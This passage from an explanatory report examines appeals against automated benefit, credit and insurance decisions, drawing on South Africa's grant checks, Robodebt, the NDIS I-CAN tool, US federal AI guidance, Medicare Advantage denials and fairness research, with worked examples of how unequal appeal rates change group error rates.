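The argument about scale is serious. The department's lawyer said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which staff could never do by hand. It can make sense to check everyone automatically and have people review only the disputed cases, but the reviewers need information that the automatic check did not have, and they need time. Spending 15 minutes on each of a million monthly appeals would take 250,000 hours a month, or about 1,700 full-time staff. Ceasing to count a sister's gift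 as income would be cheaper than hearing an appeal about it every month.

The High Court's judgment of January 2025 changed both the appeal and the underlying rule. Twala deleted the word "not" from the regulation on evidence, so that applicants "may" submit new information, and allowed people to apply at SASSA's offices. He declared the database and bank checks invalid. He also defined income as money that a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. The R700 would not count under that definition, so the woman would not need to appeal. But he allowed SASSA to keep asking applicants about gifts and other money, since it can do so without treating them as income.

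Twala also found that the checks were partly meant to reduce the number of recipients and save money. Treasury denied this and said the checks existed to exclude people who did not qualify. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but had budgeted for only 10.5 million, which at least gave it a reason to tolerate wrongful refusals. If it had published that choice, applicants would not have had to infer the policy from their rejections, and voters could have debated whether to pay a smaller grant to more people or openly set a stricter limit.

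Twala also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income threshold. Treasury's lawyer told the appeal court that the wider changes would cost an additional R93 billion to R109 billion, and that elected politicians should decide whether to spend it. This objection is stronger against raising the grant than against letting applicants submit a letter. Damons reports that the appeal court had not ruled by 25 November 2026. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends a court's order, so the High Court's ruling has not changed the process by itself.

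### Australia's Robodebt

South African applicants had an appeal process that could do little to help them. Australians affected by Robodebt had a much better one, and some won their appeals, but the government continued the scheme for years.

#### How averaging created debts

In 2015, the Australian government began a scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits agency, Centrelink, calculated most working-age payments from a person's income in each fortnight, but employers reported annual pay to the tax office. If the figures did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided their annual pay evenly across fortnights.

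In a simplified example, a woman works for half the year and is unemployed for the other half. The full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Pay according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
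| Benefit due according to the average | Not claimed | A$100 |
| **False overpayment per fortnight** | None | **A$450** |

She earned A$26,000 in the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would fall by half of A$900, from A$550 to A$100. The system therefore calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her A$5,850. But she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

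The annual figure in this example is accurate, but it is a mistake to assume that she earned it evenly over the year. That assumption suits someone with a steady job but not casual workers, students or people who move in and out of work. Many people on unemployment benefits are in one of these groups.

#### Who had to disprove the debt

The law required the government to show that people owed it money, but in practice they had to show that they did not. Centrelink asked them to explain the difference with payslips or bank statements, sometimes from more than five years earlier. If they had moved house and missed the letter, or if their old employer had closed, Centrelink could calculate a debt from the average. Officials could have asked employers for payroll records, as they had often done before, but that took staff time, and much of the saving came from giving this work to the people accused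 of owing money.

The government argued that it had a duty to recover overpayments and that people had a chance to correct the figures. Officials had also used averaging in some cases before the scheme. A mismatch between two sets of records is a reasonable ground for checking a claim, but neither the mismatch nor a person's failure to reply shows how much they earned in a particular fortnight.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, he said that across the whole scheme the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

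#### Why winning an appeal did not stop the scheme

People could ask Centrelink to review a debt and then appeal to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal could consider new evidence and replace Centrelink's decision with its own. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving tribunal member, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt.

Those rulings helped almost nobody except the people who had appealed. A tribunal decision did not bind the government in other cases, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on benefits. Other people with the same kind of false debt, and their lawyers, were therefore unlikely to hear of Carney's reasoning. The government could have appealed his decisions to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, and the dispute could then have reached the Federal Court. Instead, it accepted the individual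 results and kept averaging other people's incomes.

A court case could end in the same way. After Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. But in Deanna Amato's case, the government agreed in November 2019 to a Federal Court declaration that her debt was not valid, because averaged income could not show that she owed the money. This reasoning was now public and applied to anyone with a debt based only on averaging. About a week before the declaration, the government had announced that it would stop relying on averages alone.

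A class action on behalf of everyone affected pressured the government to repay them. In May 2020 it promised refunds, and the settlement that Murphy approved added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

After the scheme ended, a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents and testimony, investigated how it had lasted so long. In its July 2023 report, the commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. It recommended that departments identify tribunal decisions with wider legal significance and that the tribunal publish important first-level decisions. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024.

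People had no way to turn a successful appeal against a Robodebt debt into a decision about the method used to calculate it. Publishing the method would not have been enough to stop the scheme. Newspapers had explained the averaging by early 2017, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. A fairness report might not have helped either, because an unlawful calculation can treat all groups alike.

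### Australia's disability support assessments

The new tribunal will also hear appeals about Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), another system that turns information about a person into a sum of money. The NDIS pays for support such as carers and equipment. The agency that runs it, the NDIA, plans to base people's budgets on a tool called I-CAN, the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs.

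#### From an assessment to a budget

An assessor uses I-CAN and a questionnaire about the person's circumstances and home. The assessor may also ask people with more complex needs for reports from their health professionals. The assessor then writes a report for the delegate, the official who approves the person's plan. NDIS's *a new way of planning* explains that the delegate must calculate the budget by applying a method in the scheme's rules to the assessor's report. The person can spend part of the money flexibly but must use the rest for stated purposes.

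The government presents this as more transparent. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Step 2 the support needs assessment* (2026), existing plans come with no formal report on the information behind the budget, but new plans will include one. Existing budgets are also based on individual supports, which can make it hard for people to spend the money differently when their needs change. A person who can read her assessment has a much better chance of finding a mistake in it.

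She also needs to know how the assessment determines the budget. Amaze (2026), an Australian autism organisation, complained that the government had released very little about the calculation and had not tested the tool's validity with autistic people. The government's own consultation summary, *New framework planning* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), records that people did not understand how the budget system would use their I-CAN scores. *I-CANnot* (Weisenberger, September 2026) reported on a submission to the Australian Senate that questioned the tool's scientific basis. Weisenberger wrote that nobody had properly validated or independently reviewed the tool, although the government called it the "gold standard".

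Measuring needs and setting budgets can each fail independently. I-CAN might measure needs accurately while the budget method gives people too little money to meet them. Testing the tool would not settle how much support the public should pay for. That is a value choice, and the published method should state it.

#### What the tribunal may change

Officials have described the tribunal's powers in two ways that seem to conflict. *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) says that the tribunal's role in law "does not change". The tribunal takes the place of the original decision maker and has the same powers. People cannot appeal the assessment separately, but the tribunal can examine it while reviewing the plan and arrange a full or partial replacement assessment.

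At a briefing for NDIA staff, reported by Guardian Australia, a manager said that the tribunal would no longer be able to alter a plan or restore funding, and could only send the plan back to the agency for another assessment. Another manager said that staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence from the person.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Even if the tribunal keeps all the delegate's powers, the delegate has less freedom than before because the report and the method determine the budget. In an invented example, the method gives a person A$20,000 for a mobility score of 3 and A$32,000 for a score of 4.

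| What the person argues | What the tribunal could do |
|---|---|
| The delegate gave me A$16,000 although my score was 3 | Apply the method correctly and award A$20,000 |
| My score should have been 4 | Arrange a replacement assessment, and award A$32,000 if it gives a 4 |
| My score of 3 is right, but my support costs A$26,000 | Nothing, unless the rules allow an exception |

The staff briefing casts doubt even on the first two awards, because the tribunal might have to return the case to the agency. On either account, the person in the last row has the most difficulty. His assessment is accurate and the delegate followed the method, so he is challenging the rule itself, like the borrower who accepts her risk score but thinks the threshold is too strict.

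A good argument for limiting the tribunal in this way is that a fixed method treats people with the same needs consistently and makes costs easier to predict. But the method should then include a way to handle unusual needs and a way to report cases where it gives the wrong amount.

A replacement assessment also differs from South Africa's repeated database check. A new assessor can talk to the person and record something the first one missed. It is still a weak remedy for someone who thinks I-CAN itself fails to capture her needs, because the new assessor would use the same tool. If neither the assessor nor the delegate has to consider her doctor's report, the second assessment could repeat the first one's mistake.

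The Australian Parliament passed further changes in August 2026. NDIS (2026) explains that participants can now ask for an early reassessment of their plan only if their needs or circumstances have changed significantly and the change is ongoing. The agency then has 90 days to decide whether to reassess them. Someone whose original assessment was wrong, but whose needs have not changed, will therefore depend more on the appeal.

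### Design rules for benefit appeals

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that people are more likely to accept an authority's decisions if they can get a "credible second look" from someone impartial. It recommends published timelines, access to information for reviewers, and "remedies that fix both outcomes and rules". The three Australian and South African systems suggest what this requires in practice.

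An agency should tell people which record or calculation led to the decision, and let them appeal without a smartphone. It should have to prove a debt before collecting it. The reviewer should accept new evidence, including evidence that does not fit the original form, and should be able to see the data, the score and the rule that produced the result. If she finds a mistake, she should be able to change the decision herself. The agency should then correct the source of the mistake. Otherwise, a man who lost his benefit because his record still lists an old job will lose it again next month.

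An appeal this thorough takes longer than a database check, but an agency can reduce the number of appeals by changing rules that often produce mistakes.

#### From individual appeals to a different rule

The reviewer should record whether an appeal succeeded and what caused the error, such as an old database entry or a loan that the system counted as income. When the same cause recurs, a named official should have to decide whether to suspend the rule. If a tribunal finds the rule unlawful, the agency should either challenge that finding promptly in a higher court or apply it to everyone in the same position. Australia did neither in response to Carney's rulings.

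The agency should also publish the results, so that it cannot quietly settle each case. An entry in a public register might look like this, with invented figures:

> From January to March, we made 9,000 refusals under a rule that counted every bank deposit as income. Of the 600 appeals decided, reviewers upheld 420, including 390 in which the deposit was a loan or belonged to someone else. We suspended the rule on 14 April and now count only regular payments from work, business or investments. We are rechecking the other 8,580 refusals, and people do not need to appeal.

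The last line matters most to the 8,400 people who never appealed. The register also gives new applicants and their advisers a reason they can cite, which people with Robodebt debts lacked because the tribunal's decisions were unpublished. The entry contains no names, so publishing it need not expose anyone's finances.

Some agencies already publish part of this information. For example, NDIA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) has a section on reviewable decisions and tribunal cases. Such reports are more useful for changing a system if they link successful appeals to particular rules and describe how the agency responded.

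#### What US federal guidance requires

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets requirements for federal agencies that use AI. The strictest requirements, called minimum practices, apply to high-impact systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A federal system that used machine learning to decide who gets a benefit would normally qualify. Agencies had a year to adopt the minimum practices.

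| Design rule | What M-25-21 requires |
|---|---|
| Tell people which data and rule led to the decision | No separate duty to notify people of an adverse decision |
| Let people submit new evidence | A chance to appeal, where appropriate, but no rule on evidence |
| Give reviewers full access and the power to change the decision | Timely human review, but no list of what reviewers can see or change |
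| Make the agency prove a debt before collecting it | Nothing specific |
| Change rules that cause repeated mistakes | Testing, monitoring and an end to systems that do not meet the minimum practices |
| Publish appeal outcomes and rule changes | A public list of AI uses, but no register of appeal outcomes |

The memorandum's strongest provisions cover the period before and during a system's use. Agencies must test the system, assess its likely effects, train the people who operate it and consult the public. Those duties might have exposed Robodebt's averaging error before hundreds of thousands of people received demands for repayment. The provisions on appeals are much less detailed, and an agency may rely on an appeals process it already has. This avoids duplication, but the existing process may not give reviewers access to the data the model used or the reasons for its output.

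The previous memorandum, M-24-10, had somewhat stronger requirements. According to Abiri, its safeguards included notice, human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. The 2025 version kept human review and appeals but dropped the separate duty to notify people. Other laws may still require a notice, especially when an agency cuts a benefit. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the minimum practices for a particular system.

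The memorandum applies to federal agencies, but states run much of the American benefits system, including the day-to-day administration of food assistance and Medicaid. Its definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt divided annual pay by 26, and South Africa's bank check compares a month's deposits with R624. Neither calculation learns from data, so an American agency that copied either one would probably not have to follow the memorandum's rules on appeals.

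## What appeals do to errors, group differences and acceptance

Even a well-designed appeal corrects only the refusals that people challenge. If one group appeals more often than another, a system that made the same mistakes about both groups can end up serving them differently.

### The arithmetic of appeals

Let *F* be the false positive rate, here the share of creditworthy applicants whom a bank refuses. If a share *a* of these wrongly refused people appeal, and a share *s* of their appeals succeed, the rate after appeals is:

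*F* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

Suppose a bank assesses two groups, each with 1,000 people who would repay a loan and 250 who would default. In each group it wrongly refuses 100 of the 1,000, so *F* is 10%. Reviewers correct 70% of the wrongful refusals that reach them. In the first group 40% of refused people appeal, compared with 10% in the second.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reverse a correct refusal. The bank correctly refuses 200 of the 250 people in each group who would default. Suppose these refused applicants appeal as often as everyone else in their group, and reviewers give loans to 20% of those who appeal.

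| | First group (40% appeal) | Second group (10% appeal) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused before appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 28 | 7 |
| **False positive rate after appeals** | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| Wrongly accepted before appeals | 50 | 50 |
| Correct refusals reversed | 16 | 4 |
| **False negative rate after appeals** | 26.4% | 21.6% |

A fairness report based on the bank's first decisions would show no difference between the groups, but one based on its final decisions would show that creditworthy people in the second group are more likely to go without a loan. The reviewers treated appeals from both groups alike, so favouritism on their part did not cause this difference.

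Appeals can also narrow a gap. If the bank had wrongly refused 15% of creditworthy people in the first group, and 54% of those refused had appealed, the group's rate of wrongful refusals would also have fallen to 9.3%. But that requires the group with more wrongful refusals to appeal much more often.

Better reviewers would make little difference in the second group. Even if they corrected every wrongful refusal they saw, the false positive rate would fall only to 9.0%. Persuading 20% of people to appeal instead of 10% would lower it to 8.6% with the current reviewers.

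Whether appeals reduce the total number of mistakes depends on how many of the original refusals were correct. In the first group, reviewers corrected 28 mistakes and made 16 new ones. Suppose a bank makes 900 correct refusals and 100 wrongful ones, and 40% of the applicants refused in each way appeal. If reviewers reverse 70% of the wrongful refusals they see and only 10% of the correct ones, they correct 28 mistakes and make 36 new ones.

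Counting mistakes also treats a wrongful refusal and a default as equally bad. The invented bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €4,000 on a default, so the first group's appeals bring in €28,000 and cost €64,000. They are worthwhile only if the bank values the harm to each wrongly refused applicant at about €1,290 or more. Publishing the value it uses would also show reviewers how cautious to be.

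### Who appeals and who wins

American property taxes provide good evidence on unequal appeals. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, often with a formula, and owners can appeal if they think the estimate is too high. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic residents pay 10–13% more tax for the same public services. Just over half of this gap arises between neighbourhoods, because assessments do not respond enough to the features that make a neighbourhood cheap or expensive. The rest is between owners who live near each other, and appeals help to explain it.

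The researchers obtained records of appeals from 2002 to 2015 in Cook County, which includes Chicago. They compared owners in the same small area in the same year.

| | County average | Difference for Black homeowners |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who appeal in a given year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Appeals that succeed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Reduction after a successful appeal | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

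These differences are small, but they multiply. An owner with the average figures can expect appeals to lower her assessment by 1.18% a year (14.6% × 67.4% × 12.0%). With the lower figures, the expected reduction is 1.01%. Avenancio-León and Howard themselves estimate that each year of appeals widens the racial gap by about 0.2%. Over the 14 years an owner there typically keeps a home, that adds up to 2.8%, or roughly half of the gap between neighbours. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the figure may be too high if later reassessments cancel some of the reductions.

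These records show that Black owners appealed less, but not why. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, tested several explanations in an experiment with Indianapolis homeowners. They told one group of owners how much money people typically save by appealing. A second group got the same information and a step-by-step guide, and a third got both of these plus a form of insurance that paid out if an owner appealed and saved less than $75.

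Among owners who received none of this, Black and Hispanic owners were 16% less likely to appeal than others, although they were 75% more likely to say they wanted to. Only 40% of Black and Hispanic owners knew they could appeal, compared with 64% of other owners. The insurance made them 14.4 percentage points more likely to appeal than the guide alone did, but it had no such effect on other owners. Because Black and Hispanic owners responded to money that did not depend on the county's decision, Holz and colleagues infer that they expected the county to treat them unfairly.

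That expectation may have been correct. The help led many more people in both groups to appeal, but only the other owners won more reductions as a result. In a second experiment, the researchers posed as homeowners and wrote to county assessors asking for help with an appeal. Assessors were less likely to answer people from minority groups, even when the letter mentioned evidence that the assessment was too high.

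Women in the experiment faced a different obstacle. Without help, they were 43% less likely than men to appeal. Their appeal rate more than tripled when they learned how much people typically save, which closed that gap, but only men became significantly more likely to win. The savings information raised *a* for women, and the insurance raised it for Black and Hispanic owners, who had not responded to that information. But *s* may have been too low for the extra appeals to help either group much. Few people win an appeal in any one experiment, so the evidence that *s* differs is weaker than the evidence on who appeals.

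### Success rates and error rates

A high success rate on appeal doesn't prove that most of an organisation's refusals are wrong, though people often cite it as proof, because it covers only the refusals that were appealed. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover mainly to older Americans, is an example. These insurers require doctors to get approval before providing some kinds of care. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, at least in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

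Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 led to an appeal, and 93 of those appeals succeeded. The appeals don't show how many of the other 885 refusals were wrong. Even if reviewers judged every appeal correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%.

The true figure is probably well below 81%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A successful appeal also does not prove that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later.

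A random sample of refusals avoids the first problem. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) sampled 250 requests that 15 of the largest insurers refused in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read the files, and doctors examined the medical records where necessary. The investigators estimated that 13% of the refusals met Medicare's rules, so the patient would probably have received the care under ordinary Medicare. In 2019, more than 80% of appeals succeeded.

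The two figures also give a rough estimate of how many mistakes appeals corrected. People appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, appeals fixed less than half of the 13%.

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth goes much further in inferring errors from successful appeals. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used an AI model with a "90% error rate" to override doctors' decisions about older patients' care, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. According to The Hospitalist, the 90% comes from the share of claims that the insurer reversed after a medical professional reviewed them. If both figures are right, 20 out of 10,000 refused patients appealed and 18 of them won. We can learn almost nothing from those appeals about whether the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.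 NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that created the model, says the lawsuit has no merit.

However, a very high success rate is a good reason to look at the refusals that nobody appealed. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which care for patients after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Among appealed refusals that naviHealth had issued, they reversed 97%. The inspectors concluded, more cautiously than the lawsuit, that some patients had initially been denied care they needed and that the unappealed refusals were a cause for concern.

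Success rates also vary a lot between insurers. The American Hospital Association (AHA) reports that they ranged from 14% to 86% for refusals of inpatient rehabilitation. An insurer with a low rate may make better first decisions, or its reviewers may be more reluctant to admit mistakes, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

The share of decisions overturned on appeal depends heavily on which decisions are counted. In Britain, Personal Independence Payment helps people with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability, and officials decide each claim. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million first decisions made between 2021 and 2025. Tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions that reached a hearing, but only 3% of all the decisions. Neither figure is the error rate, because the 65% leaves out everyone who gave up before a hearing, and the 3% includes many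 people who received the award they wanted and had no reason to appeal.

Claimants must ask DWP to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. DWP changed the award in 16% of these cases, and only 34% of people who completed this step went on to appeal. Some of the rest were presumably satisfied or had weak cases, but others may have been too ill or discouraged to continue.

### What reviewers get right and wrong

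The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, doubts that a right to human review is the best protection against a faulty system. He argues that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, a finding he traces to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 work. He also expects wealthier people to appeal more. For example, an algorithm that predicts exam grades might favour pupils at wealthy schools. Their parents would be the most likely to challenge low grades, including correct ones, and nobody would challenge grades that were too high. Appeals could then make the results less accurate and less equal.

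Huq would prefer people to have a right to a "well-calibrated instrument". This right concerns whether the system as a whole works properly, not whether it was wrong about one person. An auditor or ombudsman would check how often the system makes mistakes and whether vulnerable groups suffer more of them. Designers would have to justify their choices against the best available technology.

Research on human judgment partly supports him. Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did at least as well, but he was not studying appeals. More recent experiments test people who receive advice from an algorithm. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have alone. Working together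 tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, a person who merely rechecks their predictions may become more likely to make them worse.

Reviewers also make ordinary mistakes. The Inspector General's team estimated that 18% of insurers' refusals to pay for care already received were wrong. Most of these wrong refusals came from mistakes in manual checks, such as overlooking a document, or from faults in the insurers' computer systems. Computer faults can do more damage because they repeat until someone notices. In one case, a system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and so treated her practice as outside the insurer's network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

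Huq's main example of a bad system is less favourable to his argument. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's fraud-detection system, MiDAS, labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were false. When staff worked with the system, about 44% of their fraud findings were false. Huq calls this little better than flipping a coin, but it is roughly half the system's rate. This suggests that human review is most useful when the system is bad, which is also when people most need an appeal. However, the staff may have handled easier cases, so the comparison does not prove that human review caused the improvement.

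The main reply to Huq is that an appeal can do more than repeat a prediction, because a reviewer can consider facts that the system did not have. DWP's figures partly support this. In January 2019, DWP changed the award in 23% of its reconsiderations. That year it began contacting claimants to ask for further spoken or written evidence, and by December the share had risen to 39%. The rise suggests that officials had been missing relevant facts, although other changes may have contributed and a changed award is not necessarily a correct one.

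Staff can also notice when a system has gone wrong. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied the child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County after a technical fault had made it display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, apparently because they had other information about the family.

The right to a well-tested system that Huq proposes would do little for the woman whose file contains a stranger's debt, because even an excellent model would refuse her from that data. His argument is strongest against appeals where the reviewer has only the data the system used, and weakest when people can bring new evidence. But his proposal is the better remedy for a fault that affects thousands of people who do not know about it.

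### Feeling fairly treated

An organisation may also want appeals because people are more willing to accept decisions they had some influence over. Several experiments have tested this.

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked small groups to use an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. They explained the algorithm's standard of fairness, then showed how each person's preferences had led to the result, and finally let the group change the division. Explaining the standard did not make the result seem fairer to people, and showing them how it came about had mixed effects. Being able to change the result made it seem fairer, even though about 80% of the groups left it as it was.

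Lee and colleagues think that control helped people realise that no division could satisfy everyone, adapt the result to their circumstances and bring a human element into the decision. Since most groups changed nothing, the first explanation may be the most important. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about appeals, because the groups had the final say, while a refused borrower has to persuade the bank.

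In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between processes for reviewing automated decisions. The processes differed in who conducted the review, whether the affected person could take part, and how long it took. People preferred a quick review by a human in which they could participate, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some of their reasons were about dignity and being properly understood, but another was that such a review offered the best chance of a favourable result.

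*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, reports an experiment with 267 people that separately varied whether loan applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether applicants could contest it. Explanations improved people's view of the information they had received, and the chance to contest improved their view of the procedure. Both views contributed to how fair they thought the decision was overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In their comments, participants wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances but also to treat everyone consistently, and these two aims are also in tension when a reviewer makes an exception.

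In a follow-up, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) combined interviews with a large survey experiment and found that human intervention did improve perceived fairness. It also mattered who the decision makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. The earlier experiment tested one form of human oversight, while the later one compared different degrees of involvement, which may explain the different results. She advises thinking of human intervention as more than a person who makes the final decision.

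People may also prefer human involvement partly because they mistakenly think it makes decisions more accurate. In another survey experiment, participants favoured procedures that gave humans a lot of control over the computer, apparently for this reason. The research on people who check algorithms' predictions suggests that such procedures are often no more accurate.

None of these experiments can establish whether a process is fair. People tend to think an algorithm is fairer when it decides in their favour, and in one online experiment this effect was stronger than that of being told the algorithm was very biased against certain groups. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) notes that a system can meet a standard of fairness without people perceiving it as fair. The reverse is also possible,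 for example if a lender gave every refused applicant a friendly phone call with a reviewer who never changed a decision. Applicants might feel better treated, but *s* would be zero and the false positive rate would stay at 10%. If the lender instead corrected its mistakes before sending out any letters, the rate would fall without applicants noticing.

Organisations should therefore measure errors and perceptions separately, and not use satisfaction surveys as evidence that their appeals work. But perceptions can affect errors indirectly, because people who trust an appeal are more likely to use it. The homeowners in Indianapolis who expected unfair treatment were less willing to appeal until they had insurance against it. A deserved reputation for fairness can therefore raise *a*.

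### Reducing the effects of unequal use

#### Reviewing cases without an appeal

An organisation can make appeal rates irrelevant by reviewing every refusal automatically, without waiting for an appeal. If the bank in the first example did this, and its reviewers were as accurate as before, the false positive rate would fall to 3% in both groups. But the reviewers would also see all 200 correct refusals in each group and reverse 40 of them, raising the false negative rate from 20% to 36%. Automatic review is therefore most suitable where reviewers seldom reverse correct refusals, for example because they only have to check whether a debt belongs to the applicant. The bank could also limit automatic review to people just above the threshold, because mistaken loans to them cost it least on average.

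Sometimes changing a rule makes individual review unnecessary. In one case the Inspector General's team examined, an insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome. Its rules allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient already had a cane. Medicare has no such limit, and the doctors on the team found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Removing the limit would help everyone in the same position without requiring each of them to appeal.

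Some states limit how much a home's assessed value for property tax can rise each year. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *Assessment Caps and the Racial Assessment Gap*, found that these limits are associated with less racial inequality in property taxes, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority or low-income residents. Owners benefit without having to appeal. But the limits can also create new inequality, because long-time owners may pay much less than recent buyers.

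#### Help with appeals

Lyons and colleagues list cost, lack of time and ignorance of one's rights among the reasons people do not challenge decisions in court. Simpler procedures can fail for similar reasons. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many had received no instructions on how to appeal or never got an answer.

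Organisations can address some of these problems cheaply by including instructions and a form with every refusal. In Indianapolis, the step-by-step guide had a large effect on whether people appealed. Some people will also need help from an adviser, who could explain the decision and check whether the agency had replied. Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest a decision depended on the officials and third parties they dealt with, as well as on their own knowledge. Such help raises the number of appeals, so the organisation should check whether people from different groups with similar evidence are equally likely to win. It could hide names from reviewers when the review does not require them.

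#### Group claims

A case brought on behalf of many people can help those who would never appeal themselves, as the Robodebt class action did. It can also cover the cost of lawyers and experts, which few individuals could justify for a single refusal. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit seek to represent everyone in a similar position, so patients who never appealed could benefit if it succeeds.

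The drawback of a group claim is that it takes a long time. The plaintiffs filed this case in November 2023, and UnitedHealth Group was still filing its response to the allegations in September 2026 (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). Several of the plaintiffs are the estates of patients who have died. A group claim can lead to compensation and a better rule, but someone who needs a place in a nursing facility this week needs a quick individual appeal.

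#### Fairness reports that include appeals

To find out whether unequal use of appeals is a problem, an organisation can compare groups again after appeals, because success rates alone are not enough. The table shows what the bank in the first example could report.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 300 | 300 |
| Appealed | 120 | 30 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 44 (37%) | 11 (37%) |
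| Wrongly refused and did not appeal | 60 | 90 |
| Wrongly refused and lost an appeal | 12 | 3 |
| **False positive rate after appeals** | 7.2% | 9.3% |

The success rate is 37% in both groups, so a report that gave only this figure would make the appeals process look fair. The groups differ in the number of appeals and in the people who never appealed.

American health insurers now have to publish some of this information, and had to post their 2025 figures by the end of March 2026, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* gives the resulting appeal success rates as 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% for plans sold on the public insurance marketplace. The 67% comes from different data than the 80.7% for 2024, so the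 difference does not show that appeals became less successful.

These figures combine all kinds of care, so readers cannot tell which services insurers refused too often. The Inspector General wants Medicare's administrators to collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved. KFF reports that the administrators are testing more detailed data collection in 2026 and expect to extend it to all Medicare Advantage plans in 2027. This data could help show whether some patients face more refusals than others.

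The number of people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal is the hardest row to fill in. An insurer or benefits agency can estimate it by having independent experts check a random sample of unappealed refusals in each group. A lender can use trial loans instead, as the lender in the specimen disclosure does.
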